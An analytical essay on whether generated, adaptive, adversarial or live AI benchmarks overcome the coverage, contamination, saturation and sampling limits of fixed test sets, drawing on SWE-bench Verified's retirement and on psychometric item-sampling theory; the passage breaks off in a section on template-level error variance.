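# Whether benchmarks that generate, renew or adapt their questions escape the limits of a finite test set

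## What goes wrong with a finite test set, and the tests meant to replace it

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a standard test that researchers give to many models to compare them. It consists of items and a method for combining the results. An item is a question or task with a rule for scoring the answer, such as a sum and its correct total, or a bug report and a set of automatic checks that the repaired program has to pass. The score is usually the share of items that a model gets right. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, add that a dataset and a metric become a benchmark when a community of researchers adopts them as a shared basis for comparing methods.

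Readers care that a model solves 400 of 500 programming problems mainly because it suggests how well the model would do on other programming problems, including ones nobody has written yet. The target domain of a test is the whole range of tasks that people draw conclusions about from its score.

Most benchmarks are static, meaning that every model gets the same finite list of items. A dynamic benchmark changes its items between uses, by any method. Whether changing the items helps depends on what was wrong with the list, and complaints about "finite test sets" conflate at least five different problems.

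### Five problems

- Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. A model answers a riddle correctly because the riddle and its solution were on a web page it trained on.
- Overfitting through repeated use happens when developers keep making choices by looking at the same test. A team tries twenty versions of a model on one test and publishes the best result, part of which is luck.
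- Saturation means that scores are near the maximum, so that the test no longer separates good models from better ones. Five models all get between 97% and 98% on a school arithmetic test.
- Sampling error is the chance variation that comes from asking only so many questions. A model that would get 80% of all possible questions right gets 76% on one list of 100 and 84% on another.
- Poor coverage means that the items do not represent the target domain. An examiner holds every driving test in an empty car park.

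Contamination and overfitting are easy to confuse because both inflate scores on familiar items, but overfitting can happen without any leak. Suppose the twenty versions are equally good, each with a true success rate of 70%, and the test has 500 items. If their errors are independent, the best of the twenty will score about 74% on average, even though no model has seen any of the items in training. Contamination is also hard to define precisely. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, count both exact and rephrased copies of test items in the training data as contamination. They acknowledge a debate about the rephrased copies, because it is hard to tell recall from reasoning in those cases.

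Sampling error is the best understood of the five. If a model scores $s$ on $n$ items drawn at random, the standard error of the score is

$$SE(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

which for a score of 80% on 500 items comes to 1.8 percentage points. Four times as many items halve it.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its leading models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest anyone has observed. It measures how close the leading scores are to each other with the index $\exp(-R^2)$, where $R$ is the gap between the first and fifth models divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the scores converge. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 counted as saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often.

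The figure of 29 is best read with some caution. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues by default use $\sqrt{n}$ where the ordinary formula has $n$, which makes the noise look much larger. Take a test of 500 items on which the first model scores 80% and the fifth 76%. The ordinary formula gives an index of about 0.10, which falls in their "low" band, while their default gives 0.90, which is "very high". In their sensitivity check, switching to the ordinary $n$ mostly preserved the ranking of benchmarks, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same band. So the finding that benchmarks saturate with age is better supported than the count. They also found that keeping test items private did little to delay saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If that holds up, leaks are not the main reason scores reach the top. Models also get better,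 and as Akhtar and colleagues point out, saturation of a valid test can mean that the task is solved.

### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test whose scores were for a time standard in announcements of new models. Its items come from twelve open-source Python projects. Each one pairs a real report of a problem with the code as it was before anyone fixed it. The model has to write the fix without seeing the tests that will grade it, and it passes only if all of them succeed. Some of these tests check that the problem is gone, and the others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 items from an earlier version and published the 500 that were kept in August 2024.

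Eighteen months later OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gave contamination as one reason. OpenAI had one model question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce either the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. In another case the hidden tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem statement did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it in its written reasoning from the project's release history. This is strong evidence that the models had seen the tasks before, but weaker evidence about how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI gave examples and did not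 estimate how many points the leaks added.

Results from two older programming tests suggest how large the effect could be. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites work by Riddell, Ni and Cohan, who compared performance on the items most and least similar to pretraining data and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may exist because common problems are also easy.

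OpenAI's other reason was that many items were broken. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. Engineers audited 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and judged at least 59.4% of them materially flawed, which is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. Often the tests required a detail, such as the name of a function, that the problem statement never mentioned. If nobody can pass the flawed problems without inside knowledge, a model that has never seen the answers can score at most about 84%, and 80.9% is already close to that limit. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, had earlier estimated that only 5% to 10% of items were faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*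 page now carries the label "Flawed". Broken items are not on the list of five because they do not come from finiteness. A program that generates questions can also produce thousands of broken ones if its answer key has a bug.

Sampling error played a small part. On 500 items, a rise of six points is about 2.3 standard errors of the difference, assuming the two results are independent, so the improvement was probably real. A two-point lead would have been indistinguishable from noise. There is little evidence of overfitting through repeated use. Brand and Denain found that the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and prompts, could raise performance by up to 20%, and they warned that scaffolds optimised for this test might not help elsewhere. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the score came from such scaffolds.

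The benchmark's coverage was poor from the start. Nearly half of the items come from a single project, the web framework Django. Brand and Denain report that 87% of all the items are bug fixes, and that an experienced engineer could finish about nine in ten within an hour. The items rarely require designing a system or working out what a vague request means. Even within this narrow range, the score did not reliably measure useful work. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three of the projects to review patches that had passed the automatic tests, and found that the maintainers would not merge many of them into the main code.

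OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, which was also a fixed list, but withdrew the recommendation five months later, in July 2026. It did so because, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months and an audit had judged about 30% of the tasks broken. Ganhotra sees a general cycle in which people adopt a static benchmark, scores climb and a newer benchmark replaces it. A new list delays contamination and saturation, but it can be just as narrow as the old one.

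### The openness objection

Suppose a test has no flaws except possibly its coverage. It consists of a million programming items, all correct and very hard, stored on a machine with no network connection and used only once. No items have leaked, no model has been tuned to them, no model scores near the maximum, and the standard error is at most 0.05 percentage points. The items still may not represent everything that people might want a programmer to do.

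In its general form, the openness objection holds that no fixed test set can measure a capability whose range of tasks has no boundary. A score supports conclusions about the kinds of task that the test items represent, and a fixed set contains only kinds that its creators thought of or happened to find. If the target domain extends beyond any such collection, it always includes tasks about which the score is no evidence. This argument doesn't depend on leaks, repeated use, high scores or chance, so the objection concerns coverage alone. Conversely, a list of every sum of two two-digit numbers covers its target domain completely but can still leak and saturate.

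It is hard to represent "all programming work" or "language understanding" with a test set because there is no list to draw from and no agreed rule that would produce one. The size of the domain is not quite the difficulty. Pollsters learn about millions of voters from a thousand because they have some way of drawing voters at random.

Raji and colleagues gave an early statement of this worry. Their title comes from a children's book about a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has rooms for particular things, such as carrots, and a last door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They compare it to benchmarks that researchers treat as measures of general ability. One is GLUE, a set of eight or nine language tasks. Its makers collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely by practical matters such as licensing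 and file format. Another is ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures, of which 45% came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. They write that the remedy "is not to add more rooms", and they prefer benchmarks for concrete tasks with a stated scope, and other methods of evaluation for anything broader.

The two case studies show that GLUE and ImageNet were convenience samples, but a more careful selection might do better. The stronger claim, that no dataset could be general, requires the domain to be open-ended. Raji and colleagues provide that premise for one part of language understanding when they observe that knowledge of the world is open-ended, while knowledge of a language is relatively self-contained. Their conclusion doesn't follow for a bounded domain, and they don't claim that it does.

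### Four ways of changing the items

Dynamic benchmarks get their items in four main ways.

Some benchmarks use a program to write their questions. GSM-Symbolic, for instance, takes school mathematics problems and replaces their values with new, randomly chosen ones. This group also includes benchmarks in which a language model rewrites old questions.

Others use adaptive selection, which picks each question from an existing pool based on the model's answers so far. A model that answers a hard question correctly gets a harder one, as in some computerised school exams.

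In adversarial collection, people or programs write items that a particular model gets wrong.

Live benchmarks take their questions from recently published material or recent events, which cannot be in a model's training data if that data ends earlier. LiveCodeBench, for example, keeps collecting new problems from programming competitions.

Chen and colleagues divide the field differently, into items from after a cutoff date, items made by rules, items made by language models, and mixtures of these. They study contamination, and their scheme has no class for adaptive selection, which does not change the pool of items.

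A simple program can write addition problems by replacing *a* and *b* in the pattern "What is *a* + *b*?" with whole numbers from 1 to 99. The pattern is called a template. The program is an item generator, which turns a random number, the seed, into an item and its correct answer. The same seed always gives the same problem. The support is the set of items the program can produce, in this case 99 × 99 = 9,801 of them. The item distribution is the probability of each item.

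Two generators with the same support can still be different tests, because they can give the same items different probabilities. If the program picks both numbers evenly from 1 to 99, fewer than 1% of its problems consist of two one-digit numbers. If it first tosses a coin for each number to decide between one digit and two, a quarter of them do. A model that always gets those problems right and gets half of all the others right would average about 50% on the first version and 62.5% on the second. The generator score is this long-run average over all of a generator's items, weighted by their probability.

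*Static Benchmarks Are Broken* argues that writing items fresh at evaluation time eliminates contamination by individual items "by construction", and that the remaining weaknesses of dynamic evaluation are tractable while those of static tests are structural. The contamination claim fails for the addition program, because a training set could easily contain all 9,801 problems. It is plausible only when a program can generate far more problems than a model could have seen. The addition program also cannot produce a subtraction or a sum of three numbers, whatever the seed, because its template is fixed. This limit is the starting point of the relocation argument, the claim that dynamic benchmarks move the finite-set problem from the items into the fixed design that supplies them. The questions are therefore which of the five problems each method solves, and whether any method solves poor coverage.

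## The argument that the limit moves into the design of the test

Supporters of generated benchmarks argue, roughly, that finite test sets fail because models can memorise them, and that a generated test avoids this failure because its generator never runs out of new items. Most papers that reason this way conclude only that generation protects a test from contamination. A few also conclude that it lets a test cover an unlimited range of tasks, and the relocation argument concerns this further claim.

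### The case for escape

Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondBench*, wrote generators for 44 algorithmic tasks with 117 variations, from adding up lists to solving Sudoku puzzles. They say each task has more than $10^{15}$ possible problems. They reason that if a training set holds fewer than $10^{12}$ problems, the chance that it contains a given test problem is below $10^{12}/10^{15}$, or one in a thousand.

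That number is less certain than it looks. Their formal argument counts combinations of settings and seeds, but different seeds can produce the same problem, as in the addition program with its 9,801 sums. For two of the tasks, they also give a lower limit of just $10^{12}$ problems, and with that few the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. Still, for most of the tasks, it seems very unlikely that a model has seen the exact problems before.

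On this basis, they claim protection only against "exact instance memorization". In their view, a model that picks up general solution strategies from similar problems has learned what the test is meant to measure. They also report that models scoring over 90% on fixed tests such as GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, get only about 50% on "equivalent" generated tasks. But their chart compares the fixed tests with the hardest group of generated problems, so the drop may reflect difficulty more than memorisation.

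In *MATHEMAGIC*, O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) take calculations from GSM8K and change the rules of arithmetic. A plus sign may mean multiplication, or every result may be 5 too high. The seed selects the calculation and the details of the altered rule. O'Brien and colleagues claim that the test is robust to memorisation. A memorised answer is usually wrong under the altered rules, but the ordinary answer is still correct for about a fifth of the questions.

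Models' scores on well-known tests fall sharply when someone reorders the answer options, rephrases the questions or adds distracting details. *Static Benchmarks Are Broken* (Rossiello and Subramaniam, 2026) attributes this fragility to the use of fixed test sets as such. Memorisation would explain it, but so would careless reading, which new questions do not fix.

*The Illusion of Mastery* (ICLR Blogposts) makes the fullest case that a benchmark can escape the limits of a finite test set. It starts from the openness objection, applied to tests for artificial general intelligence (AGI). It proposes an engine that produces an endless stream of new tasks, which would make rote memorisation "mathematically impossible".

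Peng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *The Tong Test*, also start from openness. They ask how many tasks a system must master to count as general, and argue that if $N$ tasks are too few, so are $N + 1$. They conclude that a test needs infinitely many tasks and propose to generate them in simulated everyday settings such as a home. A kind of grammar describes which objects a scene can contain, how they relate to each other and what state they are in. A task is any change from one state to another, such as filling an empty cup. Because the states form a continuous space, there are infinitely many tasks.

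### Two meanings of "finite"

The argument that a test with endless items covers unlimited tasks relies on two meanings of "finite". A test can have a finite number of items or a finite number of kinds of item. A test that asks for the sum of any two whole numbers, however long, has infinitely many items but only one kind.

Peng and colleagues' argument does not show that an infinite number of tasks is enough. Infinitely many ways of filling a cup would meet the requirement, but a robot that mastered them all might be unable to make a bed. At most, the argument shows that no finite number of tasks is enough, and even that is doubtful, because the same reasoning would "prove" that no number of grains makes a heap.

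The two numbers are far apart in the running version of the test. The leaderboard on BIGAI's *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* scores models on eight types of household activity, including setting tables, packing luggage and choosing gifts. *TongSIM* (2025), which describes the simulator, lists the same eight types. The platform may well grow, but people will have to add the new types. Peng and colleagues accept that nobody can run infinitely many tasks, and suggest using a finite selection that represents combinations of abilities.

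Counting kinds of task requires a rule, and *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) supplies one. This benchmark, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small puzzle games that give the player no instructions. To check that two games differed, its designers asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. By this rule all sums of two numbers are one kind, because a single addition routine solves them all. The designers also rejected games that only make an existing mechanism bigger. Srivastava and colleagues use such changes in size to control difficulty. Their Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves a stack of disks between pegs, has from 3 to 12 disks, and some of its many variants differ only in the letters that name the pegs. The ARC-AGI-3 rule works only for tasks that can be solved by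 a short program someone is able to write, and nobody can write one for "write a tactful letter of refusal".

*The Illusion of Mastery* makes nearly the same distinction, separating diversity between tasks from diversity within a task. Its example of diversity within a task is a game level with five adjustable features that take ten values each, which gives $10^5$ versions. Its examples of diversity between tasks are lists that people drew up, such as the 11 categories and 41 subcategories of a Minecraft test set. Near the end, the ICLR Blogposts essay concedes that generation has moved the human choice from the "sample" to the "variable", and that choosing the variables still relies heavily on expert knowledge. This is close to the argument that the limit moves into the design of the test, though the essay treats it as a matter for future work.

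### The relocation argument

François Chollet gave an early version of the argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which introduced a set of 1,000 coloured-grid puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). He made most of them without a generator, because a fixed "master" program limits how diverse and complex its tasks can be, and because anyone who works out the program can solve everything it produces.

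In full, the argument has four premises:

1. A test procedure fixed in advance has a finite description.
2. That description fixes a support and an item distribution.
3. A score on items drawn from the procedure supports conclusions about that distribution only.
4. An open-ended target domain is not that distribution.

It follows that the gap in coverage remains, however many items the procedure produces.

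The description in premise 1 includes the program, its templates and word lists, and any instructions to a language model that helps to write the items. It can be finite even if the support is infinite, as with "add any two whole numbers". In *Automating Benchmark Design* (2025), for example, the user specifies an environment, such as objects moving on a grid, with adjustable parameters $p_1, \dots, p_k$. If $V_i$ is the set of values that $p_i$ can take, the possible designs are $V_1 \times V_2 \times \dots \times V_k$. A language model then searches for settings at which the tested model reaches a chosen score. This can prevent saturation, but the search stays within the space that the user defined. Letting language models write the questions may not remove the limit either. In *BenchBench* (2026) they do so under quotas for topic, format, difficulty and whether a question is meant as a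 trap, and after each batch the system requests more items wherever a quota is short.

Software testers know premise 2 from practice, because they often check programs with random inputs. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (2026) lists questions to ask about an input generator, including whether it can in principle produce every value the tester cares about and whether its distribution is the intended one. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (2026) points out that if a generator samples only some of the permitted inputs, testing will miss any fault that only the others trigger.

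Such a gap can arise by accident. *ARC-GEN* (2025), a collection of generators that imitate Chollet's puzzles, describes a puzzle about boxes, some of which have holes in their outlines. Generating only closed boxes would have been much easier, but a faulty solution that works only for closed boxes would then have passed. As a safeguard, each generator must be able to reproduce all of its puzzle's original examples. This check finds only omissions that those examples reveal.

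An example for premise 3 is an agent that trains on computer-generated game levels and is then tested on levels with new seeds. Chollet objects that these levels are only new samples from a known distribution. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly concludes that when researchers control only the seed, the only meaningful test set is the generator's full distribution, which any sample merely approximates. If an agent has trained on that whole distribution apart from a few seeds, success on the held-out seeds shows little more than that it did not memorise the training levels.

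*Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) defends premise 4. It argues that general intelligence includes the ability to innovate in ways nobody anticipated, and that it would be "very surprising" if a benchmark for that could exist. However, it accepts benchmarks whose task is itself the goal, such as reading X-ray images. The relocation argument has the same restriction, since premise 4 can be false for a bounded domain such as two-digit sums.

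### A trillion printed items

A thought experiment, which comes from none of these papers, helps to separate coverage from the other problems. If someone ran a generator a trillion times, printed the items and never changed them, the result would be a static benchmark. How much coverage would the test lose by becoming static?

The printout contains the same kinds of item as the generator, in almost exactly the same proportions. A model's average over the whole list would estimate its generator score with a standard error of at most 0.00005 percentage points. Only kinds with a probability of around one in a trillion or less are likely to be missing, and a test of a thousand fresh items would almost never include those either.

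Printing a generator's items as a fixed list loses secrecy and freshness. Someone can steal the list and train a model on it, while a generator with a new secret seed produces new items. This helps against contamination and against overfitting through repeated use. But if a fixed list cannot cover an open-ended domain, neither can the generator that produced it. If the generator does cover the domain, then a long enough fixed list does too, and it is wrong to object that fixed lists cannot cover open-ended domains.

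Researchers already fix the questions their generators produce, on a smaller scale. Srivastava and colleagues used the seed 42 in all their experiments so that others could reproduce them. O'Brien and colleagues evaluated models on five seeded sets of 405 questions, 2,025 in all. This was reasonable, since models are easier to compare on the same questions. Readers would have learned no more about other kinds of reasoning if every model had received new questions.

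The thought experiment applies only to procedures that need no outside information once they start, because nobody can print questions about next month's news today.

### Objections to the first three premises

Given this limit, one could object to premise 1 that some procedures are not fixed in advance in the relevant sense, because they depend on people, events or revisions. Chen and colleagues define a dynamic benchmark as a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ with a transformation $T_t$ that produces a new version $\mathcal{D}_t = T_t(\mathcal{D})$ at each time $t$. The definition does not require $T_t$ to follow from a rule written down at the start. Chollet himself proposed a "teacher" program that keeps learning and draws on an outside source of complexity, such as the real world, to make new tasks.

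In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) give an example of a test with outside input. They had an AI agent develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, where it had to deal with real forms and a real review process. It succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, at a cost of about $1,000. They favour such tests partly because any task specified precisely enough for a benchmark can also be optimised for. But with so few runs, chance can outweigh the differences between agents, so the method cannot cleanly rank them. The rules for which outside input to accept, and how to score it, may also bring the limit back.

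A generator might reach every task, for instance by producing every possible program in turn, and premise 2 would then do no harm. The distribution would still matter. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* requires a generator's support to equal the whole set of permitted inputs but finds no canonical distribution over that set. An item with probability $p$ takes $1/p$ draws on average to appear, so a kind of task with a probability of one in a billion is in the support but will almost certainly be absent from a test of a thousand items.

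The objection to premise 3 is that different items may depend on the same underlying ability. In the early twentieth century the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor explains this. On his view, any sufficiently varied set of items measures much the same ability. If models are like this, a score on one generator's items is evidence about tasks the generator cannot produce. Whether skill carries over in this way is an empirical question, and so is whether the possible escapes from premises 1 and 2 work.

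### Whether the argument proves too much

The objection about premise 4 is more general. An open-ended domain is never identical to the distribution behind a test, but all inference from samples goes beyond the sample. Pollsters rely on such inference, and so does a driving examiner who watches someone drive for forty minutes and licenses them for fifty years. If the relocation argument rules out conclusions that go beyond the sample, it would seem to rule out opinion polls and driving tests as well, so something must be wrong with it.

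The poll is the easier case, because the pollster draws from the population that the conclusion is about, but the calculation still has to allow for everything that varies. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) retells an example that the psychologist Herbert Clark discussed in 1973, in which researchers test whether people handle nouns better than verbs by using some randomly chosen words. If the researchers ignore the variation between words, they may mistake a peculiarity of their selection for a fact about nouns, but allowing for it lets them draw conclusions about all the nouns and verbs they chose from. Sampling from a generator likewise justifies conclusions about all its items from a thousand of them, and the relocation argument doesn't affect that inference. Generalizing to tasks outside the generator is harder, because there is no list of all such tasks to sample from.

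The driving test does support conclusions beyond what the examiner sampled. A candidate who passes is also licensed to drive in weather they did not meet during the test. This wider conclusion rests on both the test result and knowledge about people. Long experience of human drivers supports the assumption that someone who can judge distances in traffic can usually do so on an unfamiliar road too.

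A model may lack that other half. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a test designed for people is valid for language models only if the models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Otherwise a model can answer the test's questions correctly without the understanding that those answers would indicate in a person. The paper found high rates of such failures even in models that scored very well on ordinary benchmarks. Chollet makes a related point about chess, which once seemed a good test of general thinking because people need planning and several sorts of learning to play it. A chess computer wins by other means and can do nothing else. Intelligence tests also assume that people have not practised the tasks, while a developer can train a model on millions of them.

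Premise 3 should therefore say that a score supports conclusions only about its own item distribution, *unless separate evidence links performance there to performance elsewhere*. The argument then no longer undermines examinations, which have such evidence. It still counts against the claim that generating, renewing or adapting questions escapes the limit, because more items from the same generator do not provide that evidence. Such evidence, if found, would support wider conclusions from a fixed list with the same mix of items just as well.

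A defender of generated tests can accept all this and reply that the limit may have shrunk when it moved into the test's design. A test with 100 templates may cover more than a test with 10, even though it doesn't cover everything. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) treats generality as how broadly and reliably a model performs across tasks, which makes it measurable by degrees. On that view, progress doesn't require complete coverage.

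Suppose a share $c$ of the tasks that matter lies within a generator's support, and a model succeeds on a share $s$ of those. With no evidence about the rest, its success rate over the whole domain can be anything from $cs$ to $cs + (1 - c)$. If $c = 0.2$ and $s = 0.9$, the range is 18% to 98%. If new templates raise $c$ to 0.6 and $s$ stays the same, the range is 54% to 94%, half as wide. Adding any number of items from the old templates would leave the range at 18% to 98%.

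This reply is sound, and it is the best remaining argument that generated tests can remedy poor coverage. But it does not show that they generally cover more than fixed ones. A team with time to write 500 varied questions by hand might instead build 50 templates, and would then have millions of items but perhaps fewer kinds of question. Chollet chose handmade puzzles for this reason. There is also no way to calculate $c$ for an open-ended domain, because nobody can list the tasks that matter or say how much each should count. A designer can show that a new version of a test includes kinds of task that the old one lacked, and that models fail on them, but not how much of the domain is still missing.

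## What a sample of generated items measures

Psychologists worked out what a random sample of questions can show long before anyone tested a language model. In *Sampling fluctuations resulting from the sampling of test items*, Frederic Lord (1955) asked how much a person's score would have changed if the same kind of test had contained other questions. He treated the questions as the sample, whereas statisticians usually treated the people in a study as the sample, and derived a simple formula for the error in one person's score.

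Lord called tests "randomly parallel" if each one is a random draw from the same pool of items. Suppose a woman could answer 75% of the items in a very large pool. She has a 75% chance of answering each item on a 40-item test correctly, so her number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. Her percentage score has a standard error of 6.8 percentage points, and she would score between 68% and 82% on roughly two thirds of such tests. The standard error depends only on the length of the test and the percentage of the pool she could answer. It would be the same for a pool that mixes spelling with chess and car repair as for a pool of spelling questions alone, so a small standard error is no evidence of what the pool contains.

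Longer tests are also more reliable. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from real differences in what they could score on the whole pool, and not from the luck of the draw. By the Spearman–Brown formula, a test with reliability $\rho$ that becomes $k$ times as long reaches

$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

so a 10-item test with a reliability of 0.6 would reach 0.86 with 40 items and 0.97 with 200. Ellis and Sijtsma, in *Proof of Reliability Convergence to 1 at Rate of Spearman–Brown Formula*, show that the reliability of randomly drawn tests approaches 1 at this rate even if the items call on many unrelated abilities. Anyone with an item generator can therefore make an almost perfectly reliable benchmark by asking enough questions, whether or not the generator represents anything beyond itself.

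### The Job Corps arithmetic tests

Lord's theory assumed a pool of items to draw from, and large pools and random draws were hardly feasible without computers. Foster and Palmer report that even the theory's supporters saw difficulties, in *Randomly Parallel Tests*, an annotated bibliography for the exam-security company Caveon. Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser acknowledged in 1963 that the universe of items is usually vague and that strict random sampling never happens in practice. Lord's *Item Sampling in Test Theory and in Research Design* (1965) summarised what the theory could do. According to Foster and Palmer, he granted that test makers do not ordinarily sample their items, but said they would sometimes have to, because nothing else would give their inferences a firm basis.

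Two papers took up the idea in 1968. H. G. Osburn proposed "universe-defined" tests, which draw their items at random from an explicitly defined universe, so that the score is an unbiased estimate of the score on the whole universe. Hively, Patterson and Page built such tests for arithmetic. They divided the subject into categories and wrote "item forms", each a set of rules for producing the items of one category, like a template with instructions for filling it in. One for subtraction might call for subtracting a two-digit number from a three-digit number, with borrowing in the units column only. Each test contained one randomly chosen item from every item form, in random order.

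The tests were for the Job Corps, a United States federal programme that gave its members basic education and work experience. As Foster and Palmer retell it, some trainees got round the existing test by skipping the lessons, taking the test, failing, asking what they had got wrong and immediately taking it again. The retake was contaminated because they had already seen the questions. Randomly generated tests solved this, since trainees could retake the test as often as they liked without meeting the same questions.

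The tests were highly reliable, but Hively and his colleagues had concerns about how well the scores generalised to the domains of arithmetic that the item forms represented. A test can be reliable even if its scores generalise poorly. Suppose a trainee can always subtract when there is no borrowing and never when there is. Two tests generated from the same item forms will give that trainee nearly the same score, but the score depends heavily on how many of the forms involve borrowing, which the test makers decided.

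Foster and Palmer think the technical obstacles of the 1960s have gone, because software can now produce "effectively infinite" pools of items. Caveon has a commercial interest in this view, but it is correct that a program with a random seed samples its items, which removes one of the difficulties from 1963. The universe of items is still vague, however, and the sampling difficulty now applies to the templates, which people write rather than draw at random.

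Benchmark designers can also change what a score measures by selecting generated items for difficulty. Foster and Palmer cite Jason Millman's 1974 warning that choosing items by their difficulty "destroys the random selection process", though he allowed designers to use statistics to find faulty items. Suppose half of a generator's items are easy, and a model gets all of those right and half of the others. Its score across the generator's items is 75%. If the designer removes the easy items to delay saturation, the model scores 50%, and the test no longer estimates its score across everything the generator produces.

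### Whether there is a domain to draw from

In *Behavior Domains in Theory and in Practice* (2003), the psychometrician Roderick McDonald argues that most test theory needs a domain of items that is infinite, or large enough to treat as infinite. A finite test estimates the score on that whole domain. Without such a domain, he writes, testers would be left with a "vicious particularism" in which adding or removing a single question changes what the test measures.

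A domain needs a rule of membership, which McDonald calls a denotation. A list of a test's questions does not by itself determine which other questions would belong with them. McDonald suggests a weak check for whether such a rule exists, which is whether the test maker can see from the existing questions how to write one more of the same kind. Being able to repeat this indefinitely is a stronger condition.

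McDonald's standard example of failure is a test on the keys of Beethoven's symphonies. The rule is clear, but there are only nine symphonies, so a list of nine questions covers the whole domain and a generator could only reword them. Haydn's 104 symphonies are an intermediate case, and McDonald wonders whether they might count as "a virtual infinity" for a knowledge test. He thinks arithmetic and vocabulary pass easily, although each contains several distinct skills.

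Addition problems of any length are defined by a clear rule, and there are infinitely many of them. The rule determines which problems can appear, but not how often each should be drawn. No method of picking a whole number at random can make all whole numbers equally likely, so any program has to favour some lengths over others. A model might add two numbers of equal length correctly up to ten digits and always fail beyond that. It would score 100% if the program chose lengths evenly from 1 to 10 digits, 50% with lengths from 1 to 20, and 10% with lengths from 1 to 100. All three programs test addition, and the model has no score on addition in general until somebody chooses how to weight the lengths. McDonald's condition is therefore necessary for a generator score to have a definite meaning, but not quite sufficient.

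"Every task a person could do" has the opposite problem. It passes the weak check easily, since anyone can think of another task. But the phrase doesn't specify how to produce the tasks, how to tell when two of them are the same, or how to weight them. It is unclear, for example, whether writing a letter of condolence to a colleague is a different task from writing one to a cousin. A judge might recognise most members when shown them, which is enough to reject a bad item but not to draw a sample. McDonald insists that a test maker has to ask whether a domain exists for the attribute in question, and that one may not exist.

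He also points out that the same finite set of questions can belong to several domains, which matters for benchmarks that start from old questions. A questionnaire that measures anxiety could be extended with "I feel anxious when I am alone" or with "I feel anxious when I am in a crowd". Both fit, but long extensions in the two directions might partly measure how outgoing a person is, with opposite signs. In theory, if the existing questions predict the attribute with a squared correlation of $\rho^2$, two infinitely long extensions can each fit them and still correlate with each other as weakly as $2\rho^2 - 1$, which is 0.6 for $\rho^2 = 0.8$. McDonald concedes that he does not know how to write questions that would produce this extreme case, so it may be rare. Even if it is, a set of school mathematics problems does not determine which generator should extend it, and a program that changes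 the numbers extends it differently from one that changes the wording.

In 1980 Linn, in *Issues of Validity for Criterion-Referenced Measures*, looked for domains with a full rule and found few. The examples included Hively's item forms, computer-generated spelling questions, and reading tests that delete words from randomly selected paragraphs. Most concerned narrow skills, and arithmetic was still the main example. John Bormuth made an ambitious attempt to turn the sentences of a text into questions by fixed rules. Some of the questions were meaningless, and many seemed trivial compared with an experienced writer's. A later version selected sentences with informative words, which helped, but Linn thought it could still exclude many questions that most judges would rate as better tests of understanding.

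Language models can write much better questions than Bormuth's rules could, but the domain is then whatever a particular model produces from a particular prompt. Researchers can sample this domain as often as they like, but nobody can state the rule that determines which questions belong to it. Using another model with the same prompt would define a different domain.

Linn also says that when the domain is complete, a random sample supports only an estimate of the percentage of its items that the person would answer correctly "under identical conditions". It does not show what the person knows or is able to do. A pupil who fails a spelling test under severe time pressure may be able to spell, so concluding from a low score that the pupil cannot spell requires other evidence. An AI model's score on generated items likewise applies only to the setup in which the model was tested. Srivastava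 and colleagues report that removing access to tools lowered the overall accuracy of GPT-5 on their generated problems by 16.81%, and that of the smaller GPT-5-nano by 43.95%.

### How much a template is worth

In the Job Corps tests, each item form contributed one item. Generated benchmarks often take many items from each template. The usual standard error is then too small, because items from one template resemble each other and a model that fails one is likely to fail the rest. A pollster who interviews fifty people in each of a hundred villages has the same problem, because neighbours tend to vote alike.

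Let $p_t$ be the model's success rate on template $t$ over all possible seeds. These rates differ between templates, with variance $\sigma_B^2$. Within a template, some seeds lead to success and others to failure, and the average variance from this source is $\sigma_W^2$. If a benchmark has $T$ templates with $m$ items each, its score has the error variance

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{Tm}$$

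Adding seeds increases $m$, which shrinks only the second term.

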